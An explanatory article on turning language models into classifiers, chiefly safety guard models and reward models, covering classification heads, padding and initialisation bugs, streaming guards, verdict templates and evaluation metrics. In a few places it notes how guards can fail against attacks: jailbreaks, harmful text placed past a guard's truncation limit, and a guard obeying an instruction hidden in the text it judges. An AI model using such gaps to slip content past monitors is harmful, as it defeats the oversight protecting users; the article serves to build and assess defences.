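# Generative language models converted into classifiers and how they fail

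## How a label can be read from a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A text classifier takes in a text and assigns it a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Many current classifiers are language models that developers have converted, either by attaching a small layer that outputs class scores or by training the model to write the label as its next word. The older alternative is the encoder, a model that takes in the whole text at once and never generates any. Encoders are still widely used. BERT, an encoder that Google researchers introduced in 2018, was downloaded 90 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025, according to *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025).

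In AI safety, converted language models serve mainly as guard models, which screen a chatbot's prompts and responses for harmful content, and as reward models, which score responses by how much people would probably like them. Both inherit much from the original model, including some of its faults.

### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's English vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using the others. The vector at a given position in the text is that position's hidden state. In BERT, a hidden state has 768 numbers. It describes the word in its context, so the hidden state for "die" differs between a sentence about dice and a sentence about death.

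To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix of weights and so obtains one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j))

Here u(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.49, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

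### Which words each position can use

The layers mix information between positions through attention. For each position, the network computes a relevance score for every position in the text, turns those scores into weights with another softmax, and adds up information from the positions in proportion to their weights. A causal language model, the kind that predicts the next token, masks all later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are zero. An encoder does not use this mask.

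Take the message "Kill the lights", and treat each word as one token.

| Position | What a causal model can use there | What an encoder can use there |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | Kill | Kill the lights |
| the | Kill the | Kill the lights |
| lights | Kill the lights | Kill the lights |

In the causal model, the hidden state at "Kill" is the same whether the message goes on to mention the lights or the neighbours. In the encoder, that hidden state can already reflect the later words. The causal model has processed the whole message only at the last position, so a classifier built on such a model usually takes its label from there.

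Removing the mask also changes how developers train the model. Next-word prediction would be trivial for an encoder, since its input already includes the next word, so developers hide some words and train the encoder to fill them in. For BERT, they selected 15% of tokens, and only those contributed to the training signal, whereas a causal model gets a signal from every position. Encoders also tend to be far smaller than causal models. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa has about 550 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the largest Llama 3, a causal model from Meta, has 405 billion.

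### Three designs for one decision

Suppose someone sends "Kill the lights" to a home assistant, and a classifier has to label the message safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) lists this phrase among the harmless ones that trigger a guard model.

An encoder with a classification head takes in the message with a special classification token in front. The head, a small matrix of weights, turns that token's final hidden state into two logits, and softmax turns those into two probabilities. Training adjusts the head and, usually, some or all of the encoder. On a BERT-sized network, a two-class head has 768 × 2 = 1,536 weights, while the backbone, the pretrained network below it, has about 100 million. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) built LeanGuard by putting three such heads on one shared vector from a 395-million-parameter encoder, and trained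 all of the weights.

A causal model with a head takes the same message and produces the same kind of output, but the head uses the hidden state of the last token. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) writes this step as z = Wh + b, where h is that hidden state, W and b are the head's weights, and z holds one logit per class. Training adjusts the head and either all or a small part of the model.

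A causal model that writes its verdict reads an instruction and the message, then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". Training adjusts the model itself with the ordinary next-token objective and adds no new layer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) was built from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and many later guards follow its design. Its instruction contains a numbered list of forbidden categories and the conversation, and states whose messages to judge and how to format the answer. If the first word is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories. Because the list of categories is part of the input, a deployer can edit it without retraining the model.

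A model that writes its verdict as text also yields a probability for that verdict. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) computes it by taking the logits of the two label words, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, and applying softmax to the pair. All three designs therefore get the label from a hidden state, a set of weights and a softmax. They differ in which hidden state they use and in whether the weights are new or kept from next-word prediction.

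Most well-known guard models generate their verdicts as text. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and several others in this group, and cites ShieldHead as an example of a head on the hidden states of a dialogue model. This distinction has recently become less clear. In October 2026 the non-profit ROOST added PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Musubi, to its collection of open safety models. PolicyLM reads a deployer's written policy, as Llama Guard does, but returns a score from 0 to 1 for several categories in one pass, without generating text. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) calls such systems "decision models" and recommends PolicyLM for live chat, where generating an answer takes too long.

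All these designs depend on fine-tuning, or training a pretrained model further on examples of the new task. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They keep an original weight matrix W fixed, add the product BA of two much thinner matrices to it, and train only B and A. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney put a head on a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters, they trained 12.2 million parameters, about 0.4% of the total.

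### Guard models and reward models

A guard model is separate from the chatbot it protects, so it can still work when an attacker has found a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses the chatbot's safety training. An input guard classifies the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, and an output guard classifies the response.

Liu and colleagues write prompt classification as estimating p(y | x), the probability of label y given the prompt x, and response classification as estimating p(y | x, r), where r is the response. The two labels can disagree in either direction. Inan and colleagues give an example of a safe prompt with an unsafe response, in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. Lenin and colleagues consider a harmful request for arson techniques, which can be answered safely with a refusal or an account of how investigators examine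 fires. They therefore label each response by its own content and never copy the label from the prompt.

The prompt still matters as context, since nobody can judge "Sure, here is the recipe" without knowing what the recipe is for. Na's guard has a separate head that predicts whether the chatbot complied, so that it does not count refusing a harmful request as a violation. If the chatbot refuses in its first sentence but gives the harmful procedure in its second, Lenin and colleagues label the response unsafe and mark the harm as starting where the procedure starts.

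Chatbots usually show their answers as they produce them, so a guard that waits for the complete response may flag harmful text only after the user has read it. HaloGuard 2.0 is a streaming guard with a head on every token of the response. It gives a new score after each token, so an application can cut the answer off. A generative model's causal mask suits this because the hidden state at each token doesn't depend on later tokens. Earlier results therefore stay valid as the response grows, whereas an ordinary encoder would have to process the whole text again each time.

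Reward models are used to train chatbots. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and usually people mark which of the two is better. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt asks how to embezzle money; the accepted response refuses, and the rejected one begins with fake expense reports. A reward model is typically also a causal model with a head, but the head outputs a single number on a scale instead of choosing among classes. Developers train it to give the accepted response the higher number, then use its output as the reward when they train the chatbot. A single score means little by itself, because the training constrains only the difference between the scores of two responses.

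### Counting the errors

Most results for guard models come as precision, recall or F1. Imagine a guard that screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Guard flags the message | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (900) | 40 | 860 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73, or 73 on the 100-point scale that many papers use. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a guard that flags everything cannot get a high F1. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the guard flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. This guard classifies 94% of messages correctly, but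 one that never flagged anything would classify 90% correctly.

Precision and F1 also depend on how much of the test material is harmful. If the same guard screens 10,000 messages that include the same 100 harmful ones, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same, it raises 440 false alarms alongside its 80 correct ones. Its precision drops to 15% and its F1 to 0.26. A benchmark in which half the items are harmful can therefore make a guard look much better than it would in ordinary traffic.

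For a classifier that outputs a score, all of these figures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Na argues that deployers fix a small false positive rate in advance and care about the recall at that rate. Two guards with equal F1 can differ widely on this measure. Papers also average their headline F1 over different tests (six benchmarks for HaloGuard 2.0, three families of task for LeanGuard), so a gap of a point or two between papers is weak evidence that one guard is better.

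### Where a failure can come from

If a guard model wrongly flags "Kill the lights", the cause could be the way its developers read out the label, the backbone, or the training examples. Each cause needs a different repair. For example, replacing a written verdict with a classification head does little if the training examples are at fault. The central question about converted language models is therefore which failures come from the readout and which come from the backbone or the data.

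Researchers have blamed failures on the readout, the backbone and the training data. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) faults the readout, arguing that training on a single verdict token encourages a model to rely on a few telltale features of the text. It also faults the backbone, because causal attention makes decisions sensitive to where the evidence appears in the text. Lenin and colleagues traced a failure of their own streaming guard to its training data. In their first training set, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the response.

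Few experiments separate these causes cleanly. Na trained an encoder and several generating models on the same 127,465 examples, but the encoder differs from the Llama model in attention, size, pretraining and readout, and Na claims only that a small encoder is sufficient for the task. Yousefiramandi and Cooney come closer to isolating the readout because they use the same causal models with a head and with written labels, but they gave the written version larger LoRA matrices. On the 3.2-billion-parameter Llama, it had 97.3 million trainable parameters, against 12.2 million or 24.3 million for the version with a head. Weller and colleagues provide a better way to compare backbones. They trained pairs of encoders and causal models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with nearly the same recipe, so each pair differs in essentially only the attention mask and the training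 objective that goes with it.

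## A classification head on a causal model

The last layer of a causal language model is already a classifier, with one class for every token in the vocabulary. To convert the model, a developer replaces that layer with one that has a class for each label. The new layer is tiny. Many practical failures involve its initial weights or the token position it takes its input from.

### The conversion step by step

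Qwen3-0.6B, a small causal model from Alibaba, has hidden states of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of about 151,700 tokens. Its output layer has one row of 1,024 weights for each token, or about 155 million weights in all. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) replaces this layer with a single vector w of 1,024 new weights and computes a score z = w·h, where h is the hidden state of the last token. The task is multiple choice, so the model scores each candidate answer as a separate text.

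A safety classifier usually has one row of W for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The developer chooses which position supplies h. The head then computes z = Wh + b, and softmax turns the two logits into probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For an unsafe message, the loss is 0.22 if the head gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it gives 0.2.

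Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The slope for a logit is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of that class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The chain rule then gives the gradients for the head and for the hidden state:

gradient for the head = (p − y)hᵀ

gradient for the hidden state = Wᵀ(p − y)

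The backbone learns only through the lower expression, which contains the head's weights. If those weights are arbitrary, the backbone starts to change in an arbitrary direction.

When several labels can apply to one text, a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts each logit z into a probability separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. Yousefiramandi and Cooney did this for patents that belong to more than one category, and assigned every label whose probability passed 0.5.

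### How a head relates to a written verdict

Suppose a guard model writes its verdict as a word. Let w(unsafe) and w(safe) be the rows of its output layer for the two label words, and h the hidden state at the position just before the verdict. Softmax gives each word a probability of exp(w·h) divided by the total over the vocabulary. In the ratio of the two probabilities, that total cancels:

p(unsafe) / p(safe) = exp(w(unsafe)·h) / exp(w(safe)·h)

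Taking logarithms gives the log-odds:

ln [p(unsafe) / p(safe)] = (w(unsafe) − w(safe))·h

The right-hand side is a classification head with one row. For example, let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w(unsafe) = (1, 0, 2) and w(safe) = (0.5, 1, 0). The logits are 3 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". The difference between the rows is (0.5, −1, 2), and its dot product with h is also 3. If we consider only these two labels and ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 95%.

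vLLM, a library for running language models, already uses this identity. It can load a model that answers with one of two words, subtract one word's output row from the other's, store the result as a head without a bias, and delete the output layer. vLLM's *Qwen3 Reranker* applies this to a model that judges whether a document answers a search query. The converted model gives the same score by computing a single number, whereas the original computes 151,669 logits and uses only those for "yes" and "no".

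The equivalence holds only if both designs use the same prompt and position, and each label is a single token. If the vocabulary splits "unsafe" into pieces, the head can reproduce only the choice of the first piece. The two designs can also diverge during training, because developers usually set them up differently.

| | Classification head | Text verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random, zero, or copied from the output layer | Output rows from pretraining |
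| Loss | Compares the labels only | Compares all tokens, at every token of the verdict |
| Prompt | Often the bare text | An instruction and the text |
| Position | Usually the last token of the text | The last token before the verdict |
| Further output | None without additional heads | Categories, explanations |

The difference in loss has an exact form. For an unsafe message, the text verdict's loss on its first token splits into two parts:

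−ln p(unsafe) = −ln [p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))] − ln [p(unsafe) + p(safe)]

The part before the second minus sign is the head's loss. The remainder measures how much probability the model gives to words that are not labels. Say an untrained model gives "unsafe" 0.06, "safe" 0.02 and everything else 0.92. If "unsafe" is the right label, it is already three times as likely as "safe", so the head's loss is 0.29, but the total loss is 2.81. Most of the early training therefore teaches the model to answer in the required format. Once it always does, the remainder is close to zero and the two losses are nearly equal on that token. A longer verdict adds a term for each further token. For example, in Yousefiramandi and Cooney's single-label task, the model wrote both a letter and the label's name.

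A model with a classification head can be used with or without a prompt. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) tests a method for fine-tuning a small share of a model's weights. It feeds plain text to base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and initializes their heads randomly. For models that follow an instruction, it copies the output rows for answer words such as "Yes" and "No" into the head. HaloGuard 2.0 has a classification head but also puts a paragraph on what counts as unsafe, with a list of 27 categories, before every conversation.

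Without an output layer, the model can no longer generate text, so a deployer who wants to know which rule a message broke needs another head trained on category labels.

A classification head and a written verdict can start out as the same function of the same hidden state, so any later difference between them must come from something in the table or from how much of the backbone the developers trained.

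### Which position to use

BERT's classification token comes before the text, but in a causal model a token in that position can attend only to itself. Its hidden state is the same for "Kill the lights" as for a bomb recipe, so a classification head on that state gives every message the same probability of being unsafe. At best, the head learns the overall share of unsafe messages in the training data. That would explain why a trainable token before the text did so badly in Yousefiramandi and Cooney's test of different positions. Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2*, which covers an early causal model, still lists the first token as an option for summarising a text in one of the model's classes and notes that BERT does it this way.

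Averaging the hidden states of all positions is a compromise. For "Kill the lights", two of the three states are computed without "lights", the word that makes the message harmless.

The last token is the usual choice, but pretraining shaped its hidden state to predict the next word, which may have little to do with whether the message is safe. Developers can make the last position more uniform by ending every text the same way. Yousefiramandi and Cooney append an end-of-text token if there is none, so the head always uses that token's state. The prompt for the Qwen reranker ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by an empty reasoning block, so "yes" or "no" would come right after the last position.

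### Padding and truncation

Finding the last token is harder than it sounds. Programs process texts in batches, and all texts in a batch need the same length, so a program fills up the shorter ones with a padding token. Some programs put this filler on the right and others on the left. Here is "Kill the lights" in a batch whose longest text has five tokens:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
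| Filler on the right | Kill | the | lights | filler | filler |
| Filler on the left | filler | filler | Kill | the | lights |

An old method in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, counted the real tokens and subtracted one. For this message, that gives position 2. With filler on the right, position 2 holds "lights", as intended. With filler on the left, it holds "Kill", and the head classifies the message from that word alone. If the longest text in the batch had six tokens, position 2 would be filler. The same message could therefore get different scores depending on the other messages in its batch.

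The library's developers found this error in real classifiers. SemanticDiff's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* describes it in a head on BioGPT, a causal model for biomedical text. With left padding, the head returned "silently wrong logits and loss". It was the last causal classification head in the library with this fault. Rocketknight1's *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* had already corrected the others. The corrected code, in the library's source file *modeling layers*, finds the rightmost token that is not padding, which works with padding on either side.

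Converted guards are especially prone to this mistake because generation and classification have used different padding conventions. A model that generates text continues from the last position, so padding belongs on the left. The library now sets left padding automatically when a causal model generates text in batches, according to SemanticDiff's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, and Qwen's example code for its reranker also pads on the left. The GPT-2 documentation, however, recommends padding on the right. A developer who replaces a written verdict with a classification head may keep the old padding without noticing.

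Some models, such as GPT-2, have no padding token. The library then cannot distinguish padding from text, so it uses the last position and rejects any batch of more than one text. Using the end-of-text token as padding avoids the rejection but creates a subtler error. If a text really ends with that token, a search for the rightmost non-padding token skips it, and the head uses the state one position too early. The same error can occur with Qwen3, whose padding token has the same vocabulary number as one of its boundary tokens.

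Truncation is a simpler problem. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and cutting a longer text on the right removes its ending and any closing token that the head has learned to use. An attacker can exploit this by placing harmful text after the cut. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, Lenin and colleagues score one window at the start and one at the end, and take the higher score wherever the two overlap. This roughly doubles the covered length, but at least 1,900 tokens in the middle of a 6,000-token response would still fall outside both windows.

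Truncation can also make training labels wrong. If a response turns harmful at token 3,000 and the program cuts it at 2,048, the remaining text is harmless but is still labeled "unsafe". Lenin and colleagues leave such responses out of the loss.

### Starting weights

A new layer's weights usually start as small random numbers. The GPT-2 documentation gives a standard deviation of 0.02 as the default for all weight matrices. This default was far too large for HaloGuard 2.0, whose head sits on the 0.8-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-0.8B.

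Each logit is the sum of 1,024 products, each of one random weight and one number from the hidden state. In this model the hidden states have a root-mean-square of about 4.2, which is the typical size of a single entry. Since the variances of independent terms add up, the logits have a standard deviation of

0.02 × 4.2 × √1,024 = 0.02 × 4.2 × 32 ≈ 2.7

The gap between two such logits has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one, or about 3.8. At a gap of 3.8, softmax gives one class a probability of 98% before any training. The loss is then 0.02 if that class is correct and 3.8 if it is wrong. A head that gave each class 50% would start with a loss of 0.69 in both cases.

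When Lenin and colleagues initialized the head with random weights, the gradient norm at the first step was above 500, and the classifier ended up predicting the same class for every input. They fixed this by initializing the head's weights to zero. Both logits then start at zero, so each class gets a probability of 50% and the loss starts at exactly ln 2, or about 0.69.

A zero head is a gentle start because the backbone's gradient, given earlier, contains Wᵀ. That gradient is therefore zero on the first step, and only the head changes. The head can still learn because its own gradient contains h, which is not zero. By the time the backbone begins to change, the head's weights reflect some actual labels. Lenin and colleagues also gave the head ten times the backbone's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so the head can adapt faster than the backbone.

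They give no scores for the failed runs and describe only this backbone, but the arithmetic applies to other models. The spread of the logits grows in proportion to the size of the hidden states and to the square root of their width, so a default standard deviation that suits one model can be much too large for another. The same head would have produced a spread of only 0.64 with hidden states of typical size 1. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* accounts for this by choosing the standard deviation so that the untrained model predicts either class with equal probability. Some of Yousefiramandi and Cooney's runs with a head also failed to converge, but poor initialization is only one possible cause.

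### Training the head before the backbone

A randomly initialized head can do harm even when training doesn't collapse. In the early steps it pushes the hidden states in random directions, and the backbone may lose distinctions from pretraining that the task needs. This is usually called feature distortion. Initializing the head to zero avoids it only on the first step. Keeping the backbone frozen until the head works well is a more thorough remedy.

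In *Dual-Tuned Experts*, Georgakilas, Panariello and colleagues (2026) first trained only the head, then froze it and trained only the backbone. An earlier method, LP-FT, also starts with the head but then trains the head and backbone together. They cite LP-FT as a way to reduce feature distortion and improve results on unfamiliar data. Their language experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on six tasks in which a classifier decides how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other.

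| Training on Llama 3 8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head and backbone together | 92.48% |
| Head first, then backbone | 90.89% |
| Head only | 78.67% |

The head scored low on its own because the last token's pretrained state leaves out much of what the task needs, at least in a form that a single linear layer can use. Training the backbone closed most of the gap. Head-first training scored 1.6 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, but it kept the network closer to the original. Georgakilas and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the last token's state before and after training, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. It was 43% higher on average with head-first training. The loss of accuracy may not be general, since head-first training raised accuracy from 91.35% to 92.97% on eight image tasks with the vision model DINOv2.

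Georgakilas and colleagues wanted to merge models by combining the weight changes of several fine-tuned copies in a single network. Simple averaging gave 59.55% accuracy for the six ordinary Llama classifiers and 86.47% for the six head-first ones. They acknowledge that the improvement may come partly from better heads, not only from a better-preserved backbone, because each group used its own heads. For someone who needs one guard for one task, their Llama results give no reason to prefer the head-first order. It becomes attractive if the guard has to keep abilities from pretraining that its own training set doesn't exercise, but these experiments did not test that directly.

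### A score after every token

Nothing restricts a head to the last position, and a streaming guard applies the same small matrix at every token of a response.

A guard that writes its verdict can check a response as it is being generated only by repeatedly starting over. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) simulates such a guard, which classifies the whole response so far after every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token response, this guard makes 32 passes and processes 16,896 response tokens in total, while a streaming guard processes 1,024.

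HaloGuard 2.0 has a head of two rows by 1,024 columns on a backbone of 24 layers. Only six of the layers use ordinary attention over all earlier tokens. The other 18 carry forward a state of fixed size, so the time per token hardly grows with the length of the response. With 64 responses running at once on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, each token takes 0.37 milliseconds per response.

Developers often pack several short training texts into one sequence to avoid wasting computation on filler, and block attention between them. In HaloGuard's backbone, the running state still carried over from one text to the next. Lenin and colleagues found in a two-layer test that the hidden states of one example changed by up to 0.23 depending on the text packed before it. They therefore trained without packing and grouped texts of similar length to limit filler.

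Qwen3Guard-Stream, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, has separate heads for the user's prompt and for the response. Each is slightly deeper than HaloGuard's:

x = LayerNorm(W₁h)

severity = softmax(W₂x)

category = softmax(W₃x)

LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, which protects the later layers from unusually large hidden states. The severity label is "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", where "controversial" covers content that some deployers would allow and others would not. The prompt head classifies the prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn, when the whole prompt is available. The response head classifies the response at every token, and its loss is the average over all those tokens. Training skips the category loss when the correct severity is "safe", since a safe text has no category of harm.

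A guard that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token of a harmless response had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a 500-token response would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only if two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial, which would reduce that chance to about 0.05%. Real errors cluster on neighbouring tokens, so the benefit is smaller in practice. The rule also cannot catch a harmful answer that is only one token long. HaloGuard 2.0 therefore stops when two consecutive tokens each have an unsafe probability of at least 0.70, or when a single token has one of at least 0.975.

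Token-level heads also need token-level labels, but people normally label whole responses. If every token of an unsafe response counted as unsafe, a guard would learn to flag harmless openings. The Qwen team looked for the first token at which each response becomes harmful. For every token, they had several language models continue the response from that point, then classified the completed responses with Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version that generates its verdict as text. A token became a candidate for the first harmful one if at least 85% of the completed responses were classified as unsafe or controversial. This threshold agreed well with human labels in a pilot test.

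Judging a partial response only by its continuations can place the start of the harm too early. An opening such as "To make this compound, you first need" contains nothing harmful, but models may complete it with a recipe nearly every time. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, therefore also judged the partial response by itself and was told not to guess what comes next. The boundary is the first token at which both tests find harm. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and the earlier ones count as safe. In about 86% of responses without visible reasoning, the first token flagged by the finished guard was in the sentence that human annotators had marked.

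This method takes a lot of compute. At ten continuations per token, a 300-token response would need 3,000 continuations. The method also passes on the mistakes of the guard that judges the continuations, so a streaming head can inherit faults from a written-verdict model even though it writes nothing itself.

Lenin and colleagues obtained their labels with less effort. For their main training set, a model quoted the first harmful passage of each response, and a program located the quotation in the text. They left a response out of the loss if two judging models disagreed about it. They built a later set because the guard's output depended on the prompt and not the response. For this set, they generated the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. During training, they weighted the 16 tokens on either side of such a transition three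 to five times as heavily as the others.

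## A verdict written as text

A guard model that writes its verdict as text takes its labels from the prompt, so a deployer can change the labels without retraining the model. The result depends on the prompt's wording and on whether a program can parse the answer.

### Three templates

Llama Guard's template combines the policy, the conversation and the instructions in one prompt. Inan and colleagues show an example with a conversation about stealing a tiger and a category list that includes "O3: Criminal Planning". The correct output is "safe" if the instruction is to assess the user, but "unsafe", with "O3" on a second line, if the instruction is to assess the chatbot.

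"Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the first token the model generates is the decision, and that token's probability is the score. The model then generates the category code one token at a time.

A model could memorize that O3 means crime and ignore the list of categories in the prompt. Inan and colleagues therefore shuffled the category numbers between training examples. They also removed random categories that an example did not violate. In other examples, they removed every violated category and changed the label to "safe", which teaches the model to apply only the rules in the prompt. Under a policy with no category for crime, the advice to steal a tiger should count as safe.

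*ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024) puts a single policy in each prompt, such as a definition of hate speech, and trains the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates it. Checking all six harm types takes six passes but gives the deployer a separate score for each. The highest of the six probabilities becomes the overall score. Llama Guard can work the same way if the prompt lists only one category.

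Qwen3Guard-Gen writes a severity label and a category, and for responses it adds a line on whether the chatbot refused. One of the severity labels is "controversial", for which the Qwen team had few examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labeled the other half, and the team marked a text "controversial" if the two models gave it different labels. The label marks texts near these models' decision boundary, which aren't necessarily the texts people disagree about.

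A deployer can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The Qwen team compared both modes with a version trained on only two labels. These are F1 scores of the 4-billion-parameter model on three sets of prompts:

| Test | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
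| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The better mode differs from test to test because the tests' creators drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. A deployer with some labeled examples can pick the mode that fits their own policy. But the report's headline averages use whichever mode scored higher on each test. The 8-billion-parameter model averages 90.0 on seven English prompt tests this way, but about 86 if it uses either mode for all seven. That is slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard with two labels.

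### From label tokens to a probability

For a yes-or-no verdict, the softmax over the two label tokens is:

p(yes) = exp(z(yes)) / [exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no))]

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for a 3-billion-parameter guard model that answers one question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence. If the logits are 4 for "yes" and 1 for "no", their exponentials are 54.60 and 2.72, so the score is 54.60 / 57.32 = 0.953.

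This calculation is called renormalization because it rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. It discards the probability of every other token. In the table below, the two tokens' logits stay at 4 and 1, while the sum of the exponentials of all other tokens' logits varies.

| Sum for all other tokens | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Probability of anything else | Renormalized score |
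|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.953 |
| 5,000 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.953 |

In the lower row, the model would almost certainly have written something other than a label. The renormalized score shows neither this nor the reason. The reason may be trivial, such as a preference for "YES" in capitals, but the model may also have been about to refuse the task or obey an instruction hidden in the text it was judging.

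ShieldGemma's formula has a term that can help:

[exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

LL is the logarithm of a token's probability, T is a temperature that makes the scores more or less extreme, and α is a small constant. With T = 1 and α = 0.01, the upper row of the table gives 0.94 and the lower row 0.66. The constant pulls the score towards 0.5 when neither label is likely. But the ShieldGemma Team set α to zero for their published results, which leaves plain renormalization.

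Calvi and colleagues compute the training loss over the full vocabulary, so Shieldstral should rarely give a higher probability to tokens other than the labels on inputs like those in its training data. For unfamiliar inputs, a deployer can record the total probability of the label tokens and treat a low total as an error. The score may still be unreliable when the total is high, because the probability of the chosen label is often higher than its accuracy justifies.

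### Policies that the guard was not trained on

Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation data, which follows a different policy from its training data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories instead, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions with two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own moderation classifier scored 0.856. Most of the gain came with the examples, and the original categories did nearly as well, so this test provides little evidence about whether the model follows a policy closely.

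Calvi and colleagues built a harder test in which each question names one category and some of the texts violate only a neighbouring one. For example, a text about kidnapping should get "no" when the question is whether it describes deliberate physical harm. A guard that only detects harmful content in general would fail. The test has 52 narrow categories, whose names and boundaries differ from those in Shieldstral's training data. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, reached 94.1 with nearly seven times as many parameters.

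They also measured how much each stage of training contributed, using a separate validation set:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public safety data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Public data and generated pairs | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |

The untrained model never flagged anything and was right 37.8% of the time, so 62.2% of the items were violations. A guard that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of about 77. Training on public data alone left the model below that score. The improvement came from 4.4 million generated examples, in which the same text appears once with a question about the category it violates and once with a question about a neighbouring category. Calvi and colleagues used the same idea to generate the test, though with different language models and categories, so the test probably suits Shieldstral better than its competitors.

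*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.85 on custom policies for a 4-billion-parameter guard from Nvidia. The best competing guard, Granite Guardian 3.3, scored 0.83. The results come from two sets of tests described in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025). One covers finance, tax, safety and prompt injection, and the other has five role-play scenarios. Nemotron's training data included pairs of policies and verdicts from finance, healthcare and education, so at least the finance policies in the tests came from a field it had trained on.

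OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses the strictest measure. Each prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them.

| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
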